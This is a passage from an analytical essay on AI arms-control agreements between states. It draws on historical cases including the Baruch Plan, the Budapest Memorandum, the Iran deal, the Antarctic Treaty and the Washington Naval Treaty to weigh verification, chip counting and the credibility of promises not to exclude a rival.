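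In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. The watching state can rely on its own satellites and spies, or the arming state can open itself to inspectors. Openness makes cheating easier to detect, but it may also show the watching state where to attack. An agreement therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter the arming state from cheating, but not so much that the watching state would gain by exploiting what it learns.

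Suppose an agreement needs a 56% chance of detecting a breach in time, and spies and satellites provide only 30%. If inspections can raise the chance to 80% before they reveal too much about the inspected side, any level between 56% and 80% will work, but if they reveal too much above 50%, no level will work. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They conclude that it is the main obstacle to arms control, since in their model a deal is always possible without it.

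This holds in their model even if one state could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. That seems to contradict the timing test, but the slower state can give its rival enough to keep it from arming. In the repeated game, a state with a 60% chance of breaking out would need at least 3.56 per period from restraint. The other state could provide this from the 6 they get between them if its own chance of breaking out was below about 29%. If both had a 60% chance, they would need 7.12, which is more than they have to divide. A slow response is therefore survivable when only one side can break out, but the weaker side has to give up some of its share, and almost all of it if the other's chance of victory approaches certainty.

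Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure that the programs had ended, inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons work and also protected Saddam's life. The United States was covertly supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide.

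Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off the 2003 war would not have happened. That conclusion is probably too strong, because Iraq planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended, and inspectors would have had to stay indefinitely. But the case shows how a state can look guilty while protecting an unrelated secret. An AI developer that refused to let inspectors see its servers might be hiding a forbidden training run or only the weaknesses of its military networks.

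Cheating on the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s could be detected in time because battleships took years to build and spies could see them in the shipyards. Aircraft and land forces were harder to limit. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, so only inspectors could have verified a limit, and Britain did not want inspectors to discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen. British ministers feared that if France learned of the shortage, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

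During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on nuclear weapons failed in 1964, but the superpowers reached a similar agreement, SALT I, after satellites had improved enough to monitor it. Mobile intermediate-range missiles could evade satellites. The United States at first demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realized it could not accept such inspections by the Soviets. The treaty that banned these missiles in 1987 instead allowed limited inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

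These cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but there are only a few of them, and Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was mostly from what officials said about it. Officials can change their minds about the trade-off even when the weapons stay the same. Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the 1980s partly because they decided that their generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. A government that refuses AI inspections today might later reach a similar conclusion about its own AI companies.

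### Why AI is harder to inspect than nuclear technology

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two properties: distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and integration, or how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses look alike, and when a technology is widely used, inspections also reveal information that isn't needed to check compliance.

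Nuclear technology has only the first of these difficulties. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so satellites cannot verify its purpose. But nuclear facilities are separate from most other military and industrial activity, and an inspector who sees everything inside one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal its civilian nuclear technology, but it raised no wider military concern. It also saw that inspections could convince the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would make an attack less likely.

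A military AI system may be hard to distinguish from a commercial one because the difference lies deep in its code, and the same code may control logistics, weapons and factories. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone", and arms control agreements have covered almost none of the technologies in it. For example, the superpowers failed to limit anti-satellite weapons because American officials thought verification would require inspections that would expose their most sensitive space systems.

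Vaynman and Volpe conclude from this that controls on military AI face insurmountable obstacles. Their argument is strongest against an agreement that bans military AI and permits everything else, because inspectors would have to tell the two apart. It applies less to a limit on all large-scale computing. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles in the 1930s. Spies could have verified that ban, but it would have eliminated civilian cars and trucks too. The proposed treaty to halt superintelligence would involve a similar sacrifice. A non-exclusion agreement could require less, by letting both sides use their chips freely as long as inspectors could count them.

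In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose a different solution, an "AI cartel" in which the leading states and companies would agree to make military AI look different from civilian AI. Military systems might carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special chips or stay on isolated networks. Members would audit each other's systems and deny advanced military AI to countries that rejected the standards, much as nuclear suppliers restrict their exports. Companies might join to keep government contracts or to avoid exclusion from regulated markets. American chemical companies had a similar reason to accept the Chemical Weapons Convention, because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year.

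A cheater can leave out the watermark, so a missing mark would not prove that a system was civilian. Auditors would still have to examine unmarked systems, which brings back the trade-off that the cartel is supposed to avoid. Vaynman and Volpe hope that early standards will make covert systems expensive to build. That seems plausible for missiles and drones, which armies buy in large numbers, but less so for a single model in a commercial data center.

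The cartel also depends on the major powers reaching each milestone at about the same time and on breakthroughs being fairly visible, as Vaynman and Volpe assume. They acknowledge that the incentive to cheat becomes too strong if the first state to build AGI gains a massive advantage that it can use to eliminate its adversaries. A cartel might therefore stabilize ordinary military competition in AI, but it would be least reliable in a race for a DSA, which is the case a non-exclusion agreement is meant to handle.

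### Chips, training runs and secret projects

Chips are the easiest part of an AI program to check. Large data centers use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors can compare sales records with what they count on site. *AI 2040* claims that its inspection plan would miss at most 1.5% of China's chips, but nobody has tried such a system against a government that wanted to defeat it.

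How much the missing 1.5% matters depends on the state of the technology. Suppose a country has a million chips and hides 15,000 of them (the chip numbers here are invented). If a decisive training run would take 100,000 chips three months, the hidden chips would need 20 months, which might leave time to find them. If better algorithms cut the necessary computing by three-quarters, the hidden chips would need only five months. An agreement that was safe when signed could become unsafe even if nobody hid more chips, so its limits would have to tighten as algorithms improved.

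It is harder to know what the chips are doing. A developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training, and inspectors could rerun a few short stretches to check that the declared data and code lead from one copy to the next. This can confirm a declared run, but to rule out an undeclared one, inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the chips' working time. Rerunning any part of the training also means handling the weights, data and algorithms that the developer most wants to keep secret.

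A sealed device, like the sensor at the missile factory, might get around this. It could report how much computing a data center had done, or whether a run had passed an agreed limit, without revealing anything about the model. But the host government would control the building and might tamper with the device, while the other side might add hidden functions to it. Both governments would have to examine the equipment before either could trust it. A neutral inspectorate could do the same job, but Coe and Vaynman warn that a rival can penetrate one, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq.

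Secret projects are the hardest to find, because there is no declaration to check. AI Frontiers argues that chips, computing power and data centers don't fully measure progress, because new algorithms, model architectures and more efficient uses of data may matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American policymakers said its performance surprised them. DeepSeek partly credited better algorithms. Spies might discover such an advance, but a spy who can describe a rival's algorithm can usually steal it, so the rival has good reason to treat monitoring as theft. Governments may also spread false information to make their programs look less advanced.

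Cheating is also harder to detect when AI development is spread across many sites. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some of them at several sites, and an intelligence agency would have to watch them all. Scattering data centers to protect them from attack would make monitoring harder still, because a few large sites are easier to inspect. Each side could scatter its data centers and still allow verification by declaring every site and letting inspectors visit, but a government that fears attack will hesitate to give its rival a list of targets.

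These methods could probably detect a secret program that needed a large share of a country's chips for a year or more. They offer much less protection against a small secret program that depended on a new algorithm, or against a developer that trained a permitted model openly and then improved it in secret.

### Why intended use is harder to verify than possession

Inspectors can count a government's chips, but its plans for using them leave no comparable evidence. The same model might design medicines and search for weaknesses in a rival's power grid on the same day. Retraining a civilian system for military work could take hours rather than months, according to the chapter by Vaynman and Volpe.

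Nuclear agreements have dealt with this by concentrating on materials. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, with a ban on making it into weapons. Production takes large plants and a long time. The final steps of making a weapon are small and quick, and a state can disguise them as ordinary explosives tests on any of its military bases. For the same reason, inspectors under the 2015 agreement with Iran closely monitored reactors and enrichment plants but not the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

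Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, although the comparison is imperfect. A bomb program uses up its uranium, whereas a developer can copy a finished model at almost no expense and run it on fewer chips than it took to train. Controlling chips is therefore most useful before training is complete. If one side already has a decisive model, inspectors may be able to confirm how many chips that side owns without knowing what it is about to do.

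Vaynman and Volpe suggest that because AI is so hard to inspect, states might do better to regulate how it is used than who has it. Rivals could watch for forbidden acts, such as an attack on a power grid, without looking inside each other's systems, but they could respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for many uses of AI. The victim of a drone strike or a cyberattack on a bank can still retaliate, and when rivals deal with each other repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can deter further attacks.

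A promise not to exclude a rival is also a rule about behavior, and the first clear violation could leave the rival unable to respond. The promise therefore needs a limit on something inspectors can count, set low enough that a side that cheats would need more time to gain a decisive advantage than its rival would need to detect the cheating and respond. Drafters would need to negotiate the chip limits and inspection schedule before the promise itself, and include a date by which the two sides must revise the limits as algorithms improve.

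## Past promises by stronger states to weaker ones

Stronger states have several times asked weaker ones to give up nuclear weapons, or the means to build them, in return for a promise. Much like the loser of an AI race, a state that has disarmed has less to bargain with if the other side breaks its word. The Soviet Union turned down such an offer in 1946. Ukraine, Libya and Iran later accepted similar deals, and in each case a government on the other side eventually used force against them. The promises and circumstances differed a good deal, however.

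### The American and Soviet plans of 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On June 14 the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, addressed the United Nations' new Atomic Energy Commission, which had been set up to find ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed ending the American monopoly by creating an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. Since only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors who found anyone else running one would not have to determine its purpose.

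Baruch's plan required a working system of controls, with punishments in place, before the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge of how to make them. The treaty would set out the stages, but Baruch gave no dates.

He also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be allowed to use its veto to protect a violator, because a violation could leave little time for debate. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant on its soil might need only 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret.

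Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. He restated the terms in a debate recorded in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Every party would promise never to use, make or store atomic weapons, destroy its stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, and pass laws within six months to punish violators. Gromyko argued that international control had no purpose until there was a ban to enforce. To those who feared cheating, he replied that the same objection applied to any treaty. That is true, but few treaties would put the compliant parties in as much danger if others cheated.

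The Soviet plan kept the veto, so either superpower could have blocked Security Council sanctions against itself. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko nonetheless told a private meeting in July that the Council could impose sanctions on violators, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

### What each side feared

The United States was rapidly sending its soldiers home. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, American officials saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe and would not surrender the bomb without adequate controls. President Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it. Openness was risky for the Americans too, because it could have revealed how few bombs they had. Even at the end of 1947 they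 had only 13, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021).

The Soviet Union had more to lose in the early stages of the American plan, which began with a survey of the world's uranium. The survey would have revealed the locations of Soviet mines and facilities, which would have helped anyone planning to attack them. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the United States could have abandoned the process after the survey, having given up very little, and they call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same criticism at the time. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

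The order of concessions matters. Suppose, using invented values, that secrecy is worth 4 to the Soviet Union and American disarmament is worth 10. If the Soviet Union must give up its secrecy first, it should accept only if it sees at least a 40% chance that the United States will then disarm. Dividing an exchange into small steps usually reduces this risk, because either side can stop before it has lost much. But the United States would have kept its monopoly until it destroyed its last bomb, and the Soviet Union could not have made the location of a mine secret again after revealing it.

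The Acheson-Lilienthal report, an earlier American plan that Baruch adapted, offered the weaker side some protection. It would have spread the Authority's reactors and factories across several countries, so that if the Authority collapsed, each country could seize the plants on its own territory and none would be left with all of them. Baruch kept this idea, but it would have helped the Soviet Union only once the plants were built. Until then, the United States would have had all the working ones. An AI agreement that placed shared data centers in both countries would have the same weakness during construction.

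### From the autumn talks to the December vote

By October even a Soviet adviser thought his side's position was weak. The physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn warned Moscow that it appeared to oppose verification altogether, according to Soviet documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Later that month, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On November 9 he approved Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov's proposal for permanent control with special inspection bodies, all within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

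The Americans changed their position less. Gromyko (1946), in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*, sent Moscow the text that Baruch had submitted on December 5. Baruch still asked the permanent members not to use the veto to protect a violator. His text left the timing of disarmament to a later treaty and let the UN commission decide when each stage was complete. This would have done little to reassure a Soviet government that expected to lose most votes in the commission.

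The commission voted on December 30. The Australian Delegation to the United Nations (1946) told its government that ten members approved the report containing Baruch's recommendations, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Gromyko objected that the report did not clearly place the control system under the Security Council, that its treatment of the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that a ban should come first. The report then went to the Security Council, where it could not pass because the Soviet Union had a veto. Talks continued into 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

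### Whether a better order would have saved the plan

One explanation for the failure is that the plan asked the Soviet Union to accept American superiority for an unknown period. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have taken from nuclear history, cites an argument by Boudreaux that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. The Soviet press made this complaint, asking why the United States could keep making bombs through most of the process.

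The other explanation is that Stalin would have refused any version of the plan. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash program to build a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) holds that he would not accept any plan that limited Soviet sovereignty and might prolong the American lead even briefly. Gromyko wrote forty years later, in a recollection quoted by the Wilson Center, that he had no doubt Stalin would have insisted on a Soviet bomb.

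Later offers support this second view. In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet Union proposed that the ban and the controls take effect simultaneously, which removed much of the formal dispute about which should come first. The Western majority still rejected the proposal because it thought the controls were too weak. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. By mid-1946 the American government had given up hope of a deal, and both governments were negotiating for propaganda purposes. Many American officials also expected to keep their monopoly for years, so they saw little reason to make concessions for an agreement.

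The dispute over the veto probably mattered least because, as Wallace and others pointed out, if a country broke the treaty, the rest could respond however they liked, including by war, whatever the Security Council decided.

The order of the steps therefore gave even a well-disposed Soviet government good reason to refuse, but a better order would probably not have won over Stalin. The evidence about his motives is weaker than Gromyko's certainty suggests. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If Stalin did believe this, his apparently fixed determination to have the bomb may have come partly from disbelief in the American promise.

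### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Ukraine feared Russian claims on its territory, and in 1993 the Russian parliament declared the Crimean port of Sevastopol Russian. Russia did not want a nuclear-armed neighbor, and the United States did not want the Soviet collapse to create new nuclear states.

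In January 1994, Ukraine agreed to send the warheads on its territory to Russia for dismantling in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations and American aid. In the first ten months, Ukraine was to ship at least 200 warheads while Russia supplied fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. In December 1994, Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, in which those three promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

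The exchange of warheads for fuel worked because either side could have stopped if the other did, but the promise about borders had no such protection. The signatories agreed to consult one another if questions arose, and to ask the Security Council for help if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons. American negotiators had deliberately offered "assurances" rather than "guarantees", the word they used for commitments to defend allies by force.

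Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Both times it vetoed Security Council resolutions against its actions. President Putin suggested in March 2014 that if Ukraine had undergone a revolution, it was a new state to which Russia had made no binding promises. This was a poor legal argument, but an AI agreement should still state that it covers successor governments on both sides.

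Wallace was also right about the veto. Russia could block the Security Council, but it could not stop other countries from imposing sanctions or arming Ukraine, which they did on a large scale after 2022. They would not fight for Ukraine, however. Their help allowed Ukraine to resist but came too late to prevent the invasion.

Analysts disagree about whether Ukraine gave up a usable deterrent. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and the long-range missiles were designed to hit the United States rather than nearby Russia. Ukraine also had no complete industry for maintaining warheads. But it had physical custody of the weapons, and its factories had built some of the missiles and their guidance systems. Some analysts think its engineers could have gained control of the warheads or reused their material within a year or two. Trying would have been dangerous, because Russia might have attacked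 before the engineers succeeded, and the West would probably have isolated Ukraine while its economy was collapsing. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep the weapons anyway, because no promise would restrain Russia.

Russia's behavior fits the commitment problem fairly well, because Russia was weak in 1994 and much stronger when it broke its promise. But Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up Soviet warheads in return for almost identical memorandums, and Russia has not invaded either. The promises were equally weak, so Russia must have treated the countries differently because of what it wanted from each and how each dealt with Moscow. When Belarus complained in 2013 that American sanctions violated its memorandum, the United States replied that the document was not legally binding.

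### Libya after 2003

In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. Libya had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, but it was far from having a bomb. Gaddafi wanted sanctions lifted. He may also have feared an attack after the United States invaded Iraq that March, although Libya had been trying to improve relations since the 1990s.

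Libya began disarming quickly, before the United States made its main concessions. By the end of January 2004, American aircraft had flown out the most sensitive equipment and documents. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions later that year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. No published agreement obliged the United States or Britain to refrain from attacking Libya or to protect Gaddafi's government. He had to rely on their continuing interest in trade, in cooperation against terrorism and in showing other countries that disarmament brought benefits.

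That interest did not prevent intervention in 2011, when Gaddafi's forces were about to attack the rebel city of Benghazi. The Security Council authorized force to protect civilians. Britain, France and the United States began bombing in March, and rebels killed Gaddafi in October. North Korea's foreign ministry had said within days of the first strikes that the 2003 bargain was a way to disarm Libya before invading it.

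There is no evidence that the Western governments planned the intervention in 2003, and their leaders had changed by 2011. Libya might not have been able to build a bomb in those eight years, and a bomb might not have helped Gaddafi against an uprising. Still, he had given up a weapons program that might have made foreign governments hesitate to intervene, and he received nothing in return that deterred them. The intervention may not have broken any promise. If a non-exclusion agreement did not cover civil war or mass killing in the losing state, the winner would decide what its promise allowed in those cases.

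### Iran's deal and the return of sanctions

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had far more detailed terms. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, well below the roughly 90% typical of weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. It also accepted intrusive inspections and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges. American officials estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for a bomb from two or three months to at least a year. The other governments feared an Iranian bomb, while Iran wanted relief from sanctions and recognition of its right to enrich uranium.

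Iran again had to act first. It shipped about 11 tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia in December 2015, and the main sanctions ended in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed Iran had taken the required steps.

If Iran cheated, UN sanctions could return automatically through a procedure known as *snapback*. Any participant could report a serious violation to the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, but none could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. This solved the problem Baruch had raised in 1946, that a veto could protect a violator, without asking anyone to give up a veto.

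Snapback could be used only against Iran. If the United States broke the deal, Iran's main remedy was to stop observing the limits itself. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew and restored US sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Foreign companies that traded with Iran also risked US penalties, so the European governments could not deliver the benefits they had promised. The United States had not grown stronger relative to Iran since 2015, but its government had changed and it lost little by leaving.

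Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year and then exceeded them in steps. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That month, two days before a planned round of talks between Iran and the United States, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leaders. American aircraft then bombed three nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors in July. Britain, France and Germany triggered the automatic snapback of UN sanctions in August. The sanctions returned in late September, three months after the strikes and three weeks before the power to restore them would have expired. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

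Supporters of the deal blame the American withdrawal for Iran's enriched uranium, which later served as a reason to attack. Critics reply that the main limits would have expired by 2031 anyway, leaving Iran free to build a much larger program, and that nobody forced Iran to enrich to 60%. Both arguments have merit, but the supporters' argument better explains what happened between 2018 and 2025, while the critics' is more relevant to whether the deal would have lasted. Israel, which attacked first, had never joined the deal and so was not bound by it.

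On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States attacked again, striking Tehran and other cities. According to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), Iran responded with missiles and drones and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil exports. A ceasefire followed on April 8. In June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war. It gave them 60 days to agree on Iran's nuclear program and the removal of sanctions, but they missed the August 17 deadline. Salem (2026) reported in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* that they were negotiating quietly in November.

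In early December they still had no final agreement. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the June memorandum an "available basis" for talks and said Iran wanted conditions that would prevent further attacks. In an interview quoted in Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), he said Iran did not trust the United States and wanted it to meet seven demands or take steps to build confidence first. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad under any deal, as it did in 2015. The refusal may be partly a bargaining position, but Iran now has good reason not to move first again.

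### How an AI race would differ

These four cases are a poor sample for estimating how often such promises fail. They are famous largely because they went badly, while Kazakhstan's experience has attracted much less attention. In all four, both sides also knew from the start which was stronger, whereas rivals in AI could sign before they knew who would win.

In other respects the AI case looks harder. None of the stronger states had a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Ukraine could fight on with foreign weapons, and Iran could punish its attackers by closing the Strait of Hormuz. An Iranian naval commander quoted by Xinhua said traffic there had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day. A state facing a rival with a DSA might have no such means of resistance and no third country strong enough to help it.

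Zaidi and Dafoe describe another difference between AI and nuclear technology. Once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, more nuclear weapons don't add much security, so the Soviet Union could become safe without matching every American bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being strategically useful, so a laggard that built what the leader had two years earlier might be no safer than before.

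## Past limits agreed between closely matched rivals

Ukraine, Libya and Iran bargained with much stronger states. The United States and China are closer in strength, so agreements between rivals that could not dominate each other may be a better guide to what the two could sign and keep. Five such agreements cover Antarctica, outer space, battleships, missile defenses and biological weapons. For each, a drafter needs to know how much, how fast and how visibly a cheater could have gained, how the victim could have responded, and what ended the agreement, if it has ended.

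The treaties on Antarctica and outer space are the closest precedents for non-exclusion because they bar any state from taking territory for itself. The other three mainly limit weapons.

### Antarctica

By the 1950s, seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but rejected everyone else's and reserved the right to make their own.

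At first, American officials wanted to exclude the Soviet Union from Antarctica. In July 1954 the director of the CIA asked the government to keep the Soviets out of any negotiations, and the National Security Council agreed (Dobransky, 2014, *The Eisenhower Administration's Formulation of U.S. Antarctic Policy, 1953-1959*). A draft policy that Boggs sent to planners aimed to keep control in friendly hands and "exclude our most probable enemies" (Boggs, 1957, *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat*). Under this plan, the United States would announce its claim around January 1, 1959, and eight allied governments would then have claimed the entire continent between them.

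The draft also shows why this would probably have failed. Soviet scientists had arrived for the International Geophysical Year, a research program, and had built stations on land that Australia claimed. An American claim might not make them leave and might provoke a Soviet one. A joint allied administration would have had the same weakness, since nobody could easily police boundaries there. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1958, the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to shut the Soviets out and claim territory soon. Donald Quarles of the Defense Department replied that everyone would like to exclude the Soviet Union but agreed it was impossible.

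The United States settled for a freeze on territorial claims in Antarctica. The State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* set four conditions for signing a treaty: peaceful use, an effective right of inspection, a freeze on claims, and freedom of research. Twelve governments, including the Soviet Union's, signed in December 1959. Under Article IV, in the text published by the United Nations, no party renounces a claim or a basis for one, and nothing a party does while the treaty is in force can create or strengthen a claim. Article VII, as summarized by the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023), opens every station to inspection at all times.

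The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims removed a reason to race. Before 1959, a new station could support a future claim, so each side had an incentive to build first. Afterwards, a station brought only scientific results. A similar clause would do less to discourage an AI race, because a data center makes its owner more powerful whatever its legal status.

The Antarctic Treaty has lasted more than 60 years, but keeping it has required little sacrifice. American policy in 1954 held that Antarctica had "little or no present economic value and only remote strategic significance". A country that broke the treaty would have gained a base that ships could reach only in summer. Its rivals would have seen the ships, and could have inspected the base, built one nearby and revived their own territorial claims.

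There is some evidence that the promise itself matters. Britain and Argentina went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, yet both stayed in the Antarctic Treaty and kept the fighting out of the area it covers. When interest in Antarctic minerals grew in the 1980s, the parties negotiated rules for mining and then, in 1991, agreed to ban it. But nobody has found a deposit there that would clearly be profitable to mine, so the parties have not been seriously tempted to break the ban.

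The 1954 policy also warned that new knowledge and technology might make Antarctica much more important. Governments therefore signed without knowing what the continent would be worth or who would be best placed to exploit it, and such uncertainty favors an early non-exclusion agreement. Even then, they found it harder to give up military options than economic ones. According to *Cold Calculations*, the United States resisted a ban on nuclear explosions in Antarctica until southern countries pressed it to concede, although no country had planned tests there.

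### The Moon race

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the best example of rivals agreeing to limits before they knew which of them would win. According to the State Department's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, the drafters copied ideas from the Antarctic Treaty to prevent "a new form of colonial competition". Article II, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outer Space Treaty*, bans national appropriation of the Moon by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. The treaty also gives all states free access to every area of the Moon.

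Both superpowers had landed robots on the Moon in 1966, but neither could be sure of landing people first when they signed the Outer Space Treaty in January 1967. A fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 on the evening of the signing. The United States landed people first, in July 1969, and kept its promise not to claim territory there. Its astronauts planted a flag, but Congress passed a law stating that the flag was not a claim of sovereignty.

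However, breaking the promise would have gained the United States almost nothing. Twelve Americans walked on the Moon, none stayed much longer than three days, and the last left in December 1972. Landing first brought prestige, but the United States could not have occupied the Moon or stopped a Soviet crew from landing there. The first state to build superintelligence might be able to exclude its rivals, so the American record on the Moon is weak evidence of whether such a state would keep its word.

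The treaty has caused more trouble where it restricts something more valuable, as with its ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union soon tested a system that would carry a warhead through only part of an orbit, and American officials accepted that this was not a violation. In 2024, the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to be placed in orbit. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban.

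Mining could make Article II's ban on appropriating territory harder to uphold. A 2015 American law lets companies own the resources they extract in space, and the US government argues that this does not amount to appropriating territory. Ice near the Moon's south pole may prove useful, and there may be only a few good places to mine it. A state could occupy the best one and keep others away, citing safety, without claiming to own it. A non-exclusion agreement should therefore forbid acts that shut a rival out, as well as formal claims to a right to do so.

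### Battleships

In 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit battleships, which, unlike Antarctica or the Moon, were central to military power. The Washington Naval Treaty capped each country's total tonnage of large warships. According to the U.S. Navy, the ratio was 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with 1.75 each for France and Italy. The caps were below existing levels, so most signatories scrapped large numbers of ships.

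Japan had wanted 70% of American strength. Its planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be about 50% larger than the defender's. The American fleet would be 43% larger than Japan's if Japan had 70%, and 67% larger if Japan had 60%. American codebreakers read a telegram in which Tokyo told its delegates they could accept 60% if necessary, and the American negotiators held out for that figure. This is a clear case of private information affecting the terms of a deal, since Japan might have obtained a larger share if it had kept its minimum secret.

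Japan also gained from the deal. According to *Naval Arms Control 1921*, the United States and Britain limited their Pacific bases in return for Japan's reluctant acceptance of a lower ratio. Without strongly fortified bases near Japan, an American fleet would have had to fight far from its repair yards and supplies. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that Japan's naval minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in mutual cuts because the American fleet would have to shrink too. The weaker side can accept an unequal limit if another term makes the stronger side less able to attack it. In an AI agreement, a state that accepted a smaller share of the chips might ask for stronger protection of its data centers.

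A country that cheated could not have gained much quickly. Japan kept ten large warships, so a secret eleventh would have increased its battle fleet by a tenth. Building it would have taken several years in a shipyard where, as Coe and Vaynman point out, spies could see it. The United States could have responded by building more ships than Japan could afford. Smaller breaches were easier to hide. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons, and foreign observers could not easily discover this because they could count ships but not weigh them. An AI agreement verified by counting chips would have a similar gap.

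The treaty also shifted competition to other weapons. Navies improved their aircraft and built more cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. It let Japan finish the *Akagi*, a half-built battlecruiser, as an aircraft carrier, and in 1941 that ship led the attack on Pearl Harbor. Limiting today's largest training runs could similarly encourage research into methods that could replace them.

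Katō died in 1923, and by the early 1930s officers who considered the ratio humiliating controlled Japanese naval policy. Any party could end the treaty from the close of 1936 by giving two years' notice, and Japan openly gave notice in December 1934. In November 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, the largest battleship in the world, behind screens that hid its size. The ship entered service in December 1941.

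Japan's rivals had time to respond, but their response did not keep the peace. Japan had left the treaty to get a better ratio, but in 1940 Congress approved an enormous expansion of the American navy. In 1941 Japanese planners expected their strength relative to the United States to fall from about 70% to about 30% by 1944, which was one reason to fight at once. A state that leaves an AI agreement to improve its position could also end up falling behind its rivals, and then have a reason to attack before its position gets worse.

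### Missile defenses

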